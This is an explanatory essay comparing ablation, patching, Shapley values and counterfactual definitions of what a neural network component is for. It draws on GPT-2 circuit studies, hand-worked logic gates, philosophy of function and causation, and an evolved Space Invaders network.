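# What a model component is for: single ablation, joint ablation, Shapley values and counterfactual tests compared

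## What it means to say a model component is for something

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. A much-studied case is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of that ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are small processing units. An obvious question is what each of those 26 heads is for.

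The usual approach is to intervene on the head and observe how the completion changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that researchers often infer the role of an internal part this way. Such work assumes that parts of a network adopt specific roles during training, a premise Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) state in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Researchers can also start with a role and look for the part that fills it, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes from starting with a part and looking for its role.

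Researchers have to choose which of several experiments determines what a component is for. An attention head can look unimportant when they remove it alone and important when they remove it together with a neighbour, so whether it is "for" producing a word such as "Mary" depends on which experiment they use as the definition. The same is true of any component, meaning any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a direction in the space of the network's internal values, or a set of these. The choice matters for alignment audits, which are systematic investigations of whether a model has unwanted goals or behaviours, because auditors make this kind of claim when they name a component's function.

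### The running sum and the score

GPT-2 small splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which initially encodes the token and its position. The list then passes through 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. An attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens and moves information from those with the most weight to the current position.

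Each head and MLP computes an output from the current values in the list of numbers and adds it to those values. This running sum is the residual stream. Later parts read a mixture of everything earlier parts have added, so removing one head can also change what later heads do.

At the end, the model converts the sum at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. For the sentence about the store, the useful quantity is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as likely as "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and at that value the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

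Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Mary" because it suits a network that adds its components' outputs together. A head that writes a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" adds the same amount to the logit difference whatever the other heads have written, apart from a rescaling step just before the logits. But its effect on the probability depends on the starting point, so they say that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference can rise either because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, so damage to a model that currently favours the wrong name can look like an improvement.

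### The basic formulas

A researcher chooses n components of a model to study. Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run so that it no longer carries its normal information. The behaviour score v(S) is the measured behaviour when the components in the set S work normally and the researcher ablates the other chosen components. The rest of the network stays as it was. So v(all) is the score of the untouched model, and v(none) is the score with all n components ablated, which need not be zero.

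Something has to go in the place of the missing output. The common replacement values are:

- Zero: a row of zeros.
- The mean: the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, which removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they share.
- A resampled value: the component's output on some other input, drawn at random.
- A value from a contrasting input: the component's output on an input chosen to differ in one respect, for instance the same sentence with different names.
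- A fitted constant (optimal ablation): the single value that leaves the model performing as well as it can without the component.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the fitted constant because they worried that the other replacements can give later parts of the network misleading information as well as deprive them of information. v(S) therefore always depends on the replacement value, the set of prompts and the choice of which components to study.

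The simplest measurement removes one component and leaves all the others intact:

single ablation of i = v(all) − v(all but i)

This is also called the marginal effect of i. Removing a set C of components together gives

joint ablation of C = v(all) − v(all but C)

One can also start from the other end, with everything under study ablated, and bring a single component back:

restoring i alone = v(i) − v(none)

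When the replacement values come from a second, "corrupted" input, these experiments are called noising and denoising. Noising puts an activation (an internal value) from the corrupted run into a normal run, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. They stress that neither result implies the other.

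For two components, denoising matches the restoration formula only if neither reads the other's output. In v(i), component i works normally but may receive damaged input. In denoising, the researcher pastes in the output that i computed during a healthy run, when its input was also healthy. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron uses the combination to promote "Prize". Denoising only the neuron restores "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because the pasted value already reflects the head's healthy output.

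The Shapley value takes in every case between these extremes. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members, deriving it from a few conditions on fair division. Imagine starting with all n components ablated and switching them back on one at a time, in random order. Each time, note how much the score rises at the moment when i comes on. The average rise over all possible orders is the Shapley value of i. In the general form, which *TopoSHAP* (2026) sets out for use in explaining neural networks, it is

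φ(i) = the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which the members of S come on before i and everything else comes on after it. With three components, the case where i comes first has weight 1/3, the two cases where it comes second have 1/6 each, and the case where it comes last has 1/3.

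Coming first is the same as restoring i alone, and coming last is the same as single ablation. Each has weight 1/n. If the components under study were all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a head's single ablation would supply 1/144 of the average. With two components there is nothing in between, and the formula shrinks to

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

The Shapley values of all the components add up to v(all) − v(none), so they divide the whole effect among the components. Calculating them exactly takes a run for every subset, and n components have 2^n subsets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) keeps this manageable by dividing credit among only three "players", the three kinds of input inside a single attention head, which takes eight scores per head. Treating the 12 heads in a layer as players would take 4,096. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026)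 reduces the work in GPT-2 by keeping only the terms for single heads and pairs of heads. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues estimated the values for the 256 "expert" sub-networks of Mixtral, a language model with 56 billion parameters, because there are too many subsets to enumerate.

The last formula measures how far two components depend on each other:

interaction of A and B = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

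It is positive when A and B need each other and negative when they can replace each other. A little rearranging shows how much of the disagreement between the measures comes down to this one number. For two components,

single ablation of A = restoring A alone + interaction

φ(A) = restoring A alone + ½ interaction

joint ablation of A and B = single ablation of A + single ablation of B − interaction

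The Shapley value thus lies exactly halfway between the results of single ablation and restoration, and gives each member of the pair half of the interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove the first of these relations for patching in transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT-2. They take A as one component and B as every route around it, and find that noising measures the denoising effect plus the interaction. They also extend the third relation to larger sets, which have a separate interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole set, though they give these terms the opposite sign. The results of ablating each component alone therefore do not determine the result of ablating several together.

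### Two definitions, and two meanings of "counterfactual"

Under the marginal-ablation definition, a component's function is whatever the model loses when that component alone is ablated. This definition is practical because it takes one extra run per component and requires no theory of how the network works. Under the counterfactual definition, a component's function is how behaviour would differ across stated alternatives for the component and for the rest of the model, such as other activations for the component, the absence of other components, or both. Single ablation is then one comparison among many. The Shapley value summarises many such comparisons, in which each component is either normal or ablated.

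The word "counterfactual" causes confusion because researchers use it in two senses. Some reserve it for activations from a contrasting input with a different correct answer. For example, they save a neuron's activation while the model processes "The managers" and insert it when the model processes "The manager". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, finds this too narrow and applies the word to any activation that the component would not have had on the given input without intervention, so zeros and means also count. Mueller's reason is that any of these replacements can reveal a causal contribution, even if no real input would produce the replacement value.

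The marginal-ablation definition is itself counterfactual in Mueller's wide sense, because it concerns what would have happened if one component had been different. The two definitions differ in how many alternatives they allow. A researcher who replaces one head's activation with one from a carefully matched sentence, leaving everything else intact, is using a counterfactual input in the narrow sense and still measuring a marginal effect.

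The narrow sense makes it clear that the choice of contrast determines which function an experiment can find, which the wide sense can hide. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two runs picks out components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. It will miss a component that prepares the model to name a country, because both sentences call for one and the component does the same thing in both runs. This is a problem for the counterfactual definition, which has no definite meaning until someone states the alternatives and contains no rule for choosing them. Single ablation has the same gap, though it is less obvious, since the choice of replacement value already fixes an alternative.

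### Function as contribution and function as selected effect

Philosophers of biology had a version of this dispute long before researchers ablated attention heads. Around 1960, Ernest Nagel analysed statements about function as claims about necessity. On his account, if the function of chlorophyll is to enable photosynthesis, then a plant without chlorophyll does not photosynthesise. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that the left kidney's function is to clear waste from the blood, yet a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. Cummins adds that if scientists had known only of the left kidney, the necessity account would have made everything they said about its function false.

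Removing the left kidney doesn't stop the blood from being cleaned, but removing both kidneys is fatal. The marginal-ablation definition is close to Nagel's account with a numerical score added, and the kidney is a counterexample to both for the same reason. A continuous score can show a partial loss that a yes-or-no test of necessity would miss, but there is no partial loss if the second kidney takes up the whole load.

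Cummins proposes that a part has a function relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. The heart functions as a pump because an adequate explanation of how blood carries food and oxygen around the body relies on the heart's capacity to pump. The heart also makes a noise, but that does little to explain any larger capacity. In GPT-2 small, the capacity to be explained is completing the sentence with the right name. Wang and colleagues explain it in steps: identify the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. A head's function is the step it carries out. The formulas above cannot identify that step. A one-unit drop in the logit difference measures how much the behaviour depends on a head, but the head could be copying names or marking repetitions.

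Cummins's account partly favours the counterfactual definition. For Cummins, saying that a component has a function includes saying that it has a disposition, so there must be circumstances in which it would show the effect. Looking beyond normal circumstances is a sensible way to find dispositions. But Cummins also observes that a thing may be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump. Suppose a head would supply the name if three other heads were missing, but in this model they never are. The head has the capacity to supply the name, but it is doubtful on this account that doing so is its function, because an explanation of how the intact model completes the sentence would not mention it. The marginal-ablation definition can therefore overlook real contributors, and a generous counterfactual definition can wrongly count mere backups as contributors.

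Larry Wright's 1973 article *Functions* represents the other main tradition, in which a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping is their function and making a thumping sound is not. Cummins did not accept that natural selection supports such explanations, because mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. He gave the example of some marine protozoa that have the same organ their freshwater relatives use to pump out excess water, although the marine species face the opposite problem.

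For a trained network, the nearest thing to selection is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors on the training data. Cummins's objection seems weaker here than in biology, because the changes depend on what the weights contribute to performance. On Wright's account, a head is for producing names if training shaped it as it did because it helped predict names. Evidence for that would have to come from the network's history, either from copies saved during training or from experiments that change the training data and retrain the network. Ablating the head in the finished model gives evidence about what it contributes now. The answers could differ if, for example, training shaped a head for one task and a later part of the network came to rely on it for another, or if a better mechanism took over all of the head's work.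 Some philosophers keep both concepts and use them for different questions. That seems sensible for networks too, as long as researchers don't treat an ablation result as proof of what training selected.

### When effects add up

The choice of measure makes no difference when each component contributes a fixed amount to the score regardless of what the others do. Every interaction is then zero, so single ablation, restoration and the Shapley value all give that fixed amount, and joint ablation gives the sum of the amounts for the components in the set. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an ADDER gate and show that noising and denoising each recover all of its inputs.

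Components write to the residual stream by adding to it, which gives some reason to expect their effects to add. Mueller thinks that when several causes push a network towards the same output, their effects will often add, so single ablation can detect each one. But attention, MLPs and the rescaling before the logits all respond nonlinearly to what they read from the stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is at most the product of three quantities: how far the intervention moves the component's output, how far the change of input moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between those states. The interaction is therefore zero if the later computation is linear there.

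Their measurements fit this. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and again by denoising. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the two inputs differ by a single singular or plural word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the Mary-and-John task it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation for unrelated names fell to 0.15, so a head's place in one ranking barely predicted its place in the other. They also tested 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, a kind of model used to benchmark interpretability methods. In 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs tested, so a method can do well on such benchmarks without being tested on cases where the interaction matters. The definitions agree when effects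 add up, but otherwise they can disagree about how much a component matters, or even whether it matters at all.

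## Two-component logic gates worked by hand

Two components are enough to show how far the definitions can disagree. There are only four scores to measure, so each quantity takes one line of arithmetic. Let the behaviour score be 1 when the model shows the behaviour fully and 0 when it does not show it at all. Components A and B could be involved in at least four ways:

- AND: the behaviour needs both components.
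- OR: either component is enough.
- ADDER: each component adds 0.5.
- Suppressor: the rest of the model produces the behaviour unaided, A spoils it, and B cancels A. The score is 0 when A works without B, and 1 otherwise.

| | AND | OR | ADDER | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(neither), v(A), v(B), v(AB) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Single ablation of A: v(AB) − v(B) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
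| Single ablation of B: v(AB) − v(A) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Restoring A alone: v(A) − v(neither) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Restoring B alone: v(B) − v(neither) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Joint ablation: v(AB) − v(neither) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Shapley value of A: ½ (restoring + single) | ½ (0 + 1) = 0.5 | ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5 | ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 | ½ (−1 + 0) = −0.5 |
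| Shapley value of B: ½ (restoring + single) | ½ (0 + 1) = 0.5 | ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5 | ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 | ½ (0 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Interaction: v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither) | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1 |

Single ablation detects both parts of the AND gate but neither part of the OR gate, because the model can do without either part of the OR gate as long as it keeps the other. Restoration does the opposite and detects only the parts of the OR gate.

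Every component of the AND, OR and ADDER gates has a Shapley value of 0.5, so we can't tell from that value alone whether removing the component would destroy the behaviour, halve it or leave it untouched. The interaction differs across these three gates, but it is the same for AND and the suppressor pair. We also need the joint ablation to tell those two apart.

Joint ablation of the suppressor pair changes nothing, because removing A also removes the need for B. If the behaviour is refusing a dangerous request, an auditor who ablated both components would see the model still refuse and might rule both out, although removing B alone would stop the refusals.

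All of this assumes that an ablated component contributes nothing. Under resample ablation, the replacement output can still switch an OR gate on if it comes from an input on which the component was active.

### Two mechanisms with the same scores

The OR column fits two different mechanisms. In the first, A and B each write 1 to a neuron that adds up its inputs but never outputs more than 1. Both components are active in the intact model, and either alone would be enough. In the second, A writes 1, and B reads A's output and writes 1 only if A doesn't. B is a backup, like some attention heads in GPT-2 small.

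Ablating A in the second system activates B, so v(B) = 1. Ablating B makes no difference because B was already inactive, so v(A) = 1. With both in place the score is 1, and with neither it is 0. These are the same four scores as in the first system, so every row of the table is the same. Therefore, no measure calculated from v(S) alone can distinguish simultaneous redundancy from a backup.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) illustrates the limit. It searches for dormant backups by scoring how much the size of a component's ablation effect grows once a primary set of components has been ablated. For B, the effect grows from 0 to 1 in both systems. The score is a good way to find candidates, but it would just as readily pick out a component that had been working all along.

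To tell the systems apart, a researcher has to look at B's output in the intact run, which is 1 in the first system and 0 in the second. An intervention can use the same information by ablating A while holding B at its intact-run output, so that B cannot respond to the ablation. The score then stays at 1 in the first system and falls to 0 in the second. This measurement differs from v(B), which lets B run normally and therefore switch on in the second system when A is ablated.

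### Rocks, boulders and dependence

Philosophers met these problems while trying to define a cause. The best-known counterfactual theory of causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, is David Lewis's, published in 1973. In Lewis's terms, event E depends on event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Single ablation tests the second condition.

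Mueller uses a standard example to show where the test fails. In the overdetermination version, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so the shattering depends on neither throw. In the preemption version, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle before Billy's can hit it. The shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, even though her rock broke the bottle. A component with a dormant backup is in the same position as Suzy's throw.

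Lewis counted C as a cause of E whenever a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. This definition doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have hit if hers had missed, so the last event in the chain doesn't depend on the one before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about preemption led Lewis to propose a fairly radical revision of the theory in 2000.

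Dependence is not transitive, because it can hold at each step of a chain but fail from one end to the other. *The Intransitivity of Causation* (Hitchcock, 2001) reports an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never come loose.

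The boulder (A) and the ducking (B) are a suppressor pair. Removing the boulder changes nothing, but removing the ducking is fatal. Mueller expects such failures to be common in neural networks because so many routes connect one component to another. The exception is a bottleneck, a point through which all the information has to pass. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret easily.

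This matters for circuits, which are subsets of components and connections said to carry out a task. If researchers keep only the components whose ablation changes the model's output, they can miss those that explain how an intermediate step arises. Earlier work on Pythia-70M, a small language model, had found an internal feature that helps continue numbered lists, but the published circuit included nothing leading into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output, and found detectors for particular numbers in the first layer, number sequences in the second and increasing sequences in the third.

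### Holding other factors at other values

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) repaired the counterfactual account by letting the other factors vary. It says C can cause E if E depends on C under some contingency, in which other factors may take values they did not actually have. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. If the second match had been unlit, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first match is a cause. By the same argument, so is the second. This matches the restoration test for an OR gate, where the behaviour depends on A once B is ablated.

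Without a further restriction, Billy would count as a cause even when Suzy's rock arrives first, because the shattering depends on Billy's throw if we imagine that Suzy never threw. Halpern and Pearl therefore exclude contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the effect. They also have to add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If the only variables are who throws and whether the bottle shatters, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, as A and B are in the OR column. The added variables show the difference between them, just as looking at B's activity does in a network.

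Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a later version that is stricter and easier to apply. It allows other factors to be frozen only at their actual values. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of frozen facts makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause. The test of Suzy's throw is the experiment described above for the backup, in which the researcher ablates A and holds B at its intact output.

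The two versions differ on simultaneous redundancy. When either match alone would have burned the forest, Halpern's 2015 definition makes the two matches together a cause and each one only part of a cause. When the fire needs both matches, each is a cause by itself. The stricter 2015 definition therefore distinguishes OR from AND, which the earlier one does not. Applied to a network, the 2015 definition suggests reporting the smallest set of components whose removal changes the output, which for a simultaneous OR gate is both components.

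Another of Halpern's examples shows the problem with allowing too many contingencies. An assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. The earlier definition makes the antidote a cause of the person's survival, because survival would have depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned. The 2015 definition does not, although the antidote is still part of a cause. A component that would cancel a suppressor is like the antidote in a run where the suppressor is inactive. Halpern doesn't think anyone can show convincingly that a definition is the right one, only that it is useful.

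### Mueller's advice, and the continuity objection

Mueller concludes that counterfactual methods are still the best available for networks, where researchers can set any internal value, but that they need more than one kind of intervention. Mueller's first recommendation is to ablate a component when it is active (a negative counterfactual) and inject a high activation when it is not (a positive counterfactual). A component goes into the circuit if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if injecting a high activation produces the behaviour. Injection would find both parts of an OR gate.

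Mueller also recommends ablating sets of components. There are too many sets to test them all, so a reasonable compromise is a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. Varied data can also help. For example, two neurons might both make country names more likely, one by responding to geographical terms and the other to political terms. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a broader set would show the difference. Mueller also proposes building toy models with known cases of overdetermination and preemption, so that researchers can check whether a method finds them.

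Simple ablation finds a component with a backup only if the backup is imperfect. Mueller says that it would find the component and miss only the backup, but in the OR column, ablating A has no effect because B takes over completely. If B could restore only 0.7 of the behaviour, ablating A would reduce the behaviour by 0.3, and ablating B would still have no effect. A researcher would then find A but underestimate its contribution by 70%.

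Mueller argues that redundancy remains a problem in networks, though in a different form, even though networks are continuous while rocks and bottles are all-or-nothing. Continuity doesn't guarantee that redundant components will show up as small partial causes. One neuron may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Several neurons can also push a later one so far that it barely responds to losing any one of them. Researchers also usually set a threshold and discard whatever falls below it, which reduces a continuous measurement to a yes or a no.

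The reply is sound, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Mueller concedes that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Even so, Mueller disputes that missing a few causes is acceptable. Some kinds of behaviour may be more likely than others to have redundant mechanisms, in which case the omissions would be systematic. That would be a serious problem for an audit if the unwanted behaviour were one of those kinds.

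### Looking for gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues turned the comparison of AND, OR and ADDER into a method for finding gates in a real model. They work with connections between components, and treat a component and its incoming connections as a gate. Their proof for two inputs starts with an AND gate. Corrupting either input in a normal run switches the gate off, so noising finds both. Restoring either input in a corrupted run leaves the gate off because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. In an OR gate, noising one input leaves the gate on, while denoising either one switches it on, so only denoising finds them.

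Many circuit searches test connections in a model that is already partly corrupted, which changes what they find. In a greedy search that uses noising, corrupting the first input of an OR gate has no effect, so the search leaves it corrupted. Corrupting the second input then has a large effect, because the gate has no other support, so the search keeps that input. The resulting circuit includes only one of the gate's two inputs, and which one depends on the order of testing.

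A circuit that includes only one of an OR gate's two inputs is faithful, meaning it reproduces the behaviour by itself. But it is not complete, because it leaves out the other input, which also contributes. If the circuit were removed from the model, the other input would keep the gate working.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only when the two searches return circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections appear only in that circuit and are mislabeled AND.

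Chen and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small on three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, and grammatical agreement. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone, as expected if noising had been missing parts of OR gates. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Across 30 seeds on the Mary-and-John task, with 1,000 connections per circuit, the noising circuits found by the search method EdgePruning differed from one another by about 90 more connections, on average, than the combined circuits did. The combined circuits were no better at reproducing the behaviour by themselves, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

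The measured proportions of gates depend heavily on the search method. A greedy search called ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EdgePruning and a gradient-based method, EAP, returned far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also returned few AND connections. Chen and colleagues explain that ACDC keeps everything above a threshold, while the others favour connections with large individual effects. So the proportions don't reliably show how common each gate is in GPT-2 small, and a method that ranks connections by individual effect will make redundancy look rare.

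The OR gates are still some evidence for the simultaneous redundancy that Mueller could not point to. Cutting the connection from A to a later component does not change what B receives from A, so a backup that activates only when A fails stays inactive. If the later component keeps working, something else must already have been supporting it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the equivalent step in the Halpern-Pearl framework, which is to study causation along one path by fixing everything off the path at its actual value.

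Chen and colleagues found that removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. They also found that the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, whereas an AND gate usually combined different functions. However, cutting a connection that does nothing also has little effect, and the labels depend on matching the sizes of two circuits, so the evidence is only suggestive.

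### When every patch flips a decision and no ablation does

So far the disagreements have come from interactions. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that patching and ablation can disagree even when the components' contributions are just added together. In the simplest case, two components write to a score, and the model gives one answer if the score is positive and another if it is negative. On input X each component writes 1, so the score is 2. On input Y each writes −0.5, so the score is −1.

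In the run on Y, patching in one component's output from X gives a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating that component by setting its output to zero gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. The same is true of the other component. Khemais extends the construction to any larger number of components by adding a constant to the score.

In general, a patch changes the score by the difference between a component's outputs on the two inputs, while ablation only removes its output on the current input. Either change can be larger than the other. The two tests disagree here because they use different replacement values and the score is then reduced to a yes or a no. Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since any one of the patches is enough. The final decision is redundant in that sense, but the interaction in this example is zero. When effects are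 additive, single ablation, restoration and the Shapley value agree only if the replacement value stays the same throughout.

Khemais also looked for the effect in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker indicated whether the network should take the displayed key literally or decode it first. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped 85% of answers. Ablating the same site left 57% of answers correct, so the component mattered by both tests. The tests disagree less sharply here than in the theorem, but an experimenter with only the ablation result would have thought the component much less important.

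### Where gradient estimates of patching fail

Patching every component of a large model separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. They calculate how steeply the output changes with each component's activation, then multiply that slope by the change a patch would make to the activation. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation.

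The simplest case where a slope-based estimate of ablation fails is saturation. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs but never outputs more than 1, and its only input is a 2 from a single component. Ablating the component lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0. But the output is flat around an input of 2, so the slope and the estimated effect are both zero, even though no other component duplicates this one's contribution.

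Attention can hide an effect in a similar way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the attention score has changed by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, that is about 6.9, and the slope at the starting point gives little indication of the effect of a change that large.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with actual patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error for the five most influential components as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was between 7% and 69% across 14 combinations of model and task, and 18% on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. On that task, a head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by actual patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the head's effect by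 a factor of 4.4.

Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, and correcting only for the curvature of the component's own activation function produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term that measures curvature through the whole downstream network. Applying this correction in five steps reduced the error in GPT-2 small from 18% to 3%. It helped less with factual recall, where the error fell by 4 to 11 percentage points and stayed above 30% in every model. In Pythia-410M on the Mary-and-John task, a single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but using five steps reduced it to 18%.

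Zhang and Wang also use the same curvature term to flag unreliable estimates. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Researchers can then run the more compute-intensive calculation on just the flagged components.

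All of these corrections aim to estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Patching several together adds a curvature term for each pair, which Zhang and Wang leave out because the number of calculations would grow with the square of the number of components. In the OR gate above, even a perfect estimate of single ablation would give both components a score of zero.

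## A game-playing network and the Shapley value

The definitions can disagree in hand-built gates, and Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found that they also disagree in a network that was not designed by hand. The network plays the arcade game Space Invaders and was small enough for them to test about 70,000 combinations of missing parts and then trace the disagreement to two connections.

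The player moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate program reduces each screen to six numbers. The network has 12 input neurons because it receives the numbers for two frames at a time, so that it can detect which way the shots are moving. Each of its six output neurons stands for one action, and one of the actions is to do nothing. Fakhar and Hilgetag used an evolutionary algorithm to wire the network. The algorithm changed neurons and connections at random, scored the resulting networks on the game and bred the next generation from the best 30%. They ran it 32 times and kept the best network, which has 19 neurons and 51 connections.

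The network was a weak player, with a mean score of 337, compared with 148 for random play and an average of 1,652 for people. But it used what was on the screen, since its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it random numbers instead.

### Why losing one connection hurt more than losing eleven

Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced one neuron at a time by cutting all its connections. For each lesion, as neuroscientists call an ablation, they collected 512 scores, each averaged over 16 games. Silencing either of two input neurons, −1 and −9 (inputs have negative labels), harmed performance most. Silencing neuron 0, an output, made almost no difference.

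They then cut the 51 connections one at a time. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. This is odd, because silencing neuron 0 was harmless, even though it removes that connection and ten others.

The Shapley analysis used 1,000 random orders of the parts. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection ranked first among the connections. Input −4 and its connection to neuron 0 both had negative Shapley values, so the score was higher on average without them. Single ablation had given that connection hardly any importance.

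Neuron 0's action is to do nothing. Input −4 excites this neuron, and its self-connection inhibits it. Neuron 4, which represents one of the network's most frequent actions, gets much of its drive from input −1. The two inputs tend to move in opposite directions, so when −1 is weak, −4 is likely to be strong. In the intact network, the self-connection inhibits neuron 0 enough that the network still selects neuron 4's action. Without the self-connection, the network selects neuron 0's action instead, and the player stops moving.

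Cutting the connection from −4 as well restores the score, because neuron 0 no longer receives the input that was exciting it. Cutting only the connection from −4 changes nothing, because the self-connection was already cancelling its effect. This is the suppressor pair from the previous section, with the connection from −4 as A and the self-connection as B, and the measured effects follow the same pattern as the scores there.

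Fakhar and Hilgetag also estimated the interaction for every pair of connections. They treated the pair as one component, calculated its Shapley value, and subtracted the value each member had when the other was missing. These two connections had by far the strongest positive interaction. In several other pairs, too, a second lesion undid the harm of the first. The number of such pairs is uncertain because it depends on a cutoff that Fakhar and Hilgetag call arbitrary, and because they could sample only 100 random orders for this analysis.

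The wiring explains the connections' scores better than the neurons' scores. The player freezes when the input from −4 arrives but neuron 0's self-connection is missing. Silencing whole neurons never produces that state, because silencing neuron 0 removes the neuron along with its self-connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's top rank to the self-connection, but that rank must reflect some other effect, which they do not identify.

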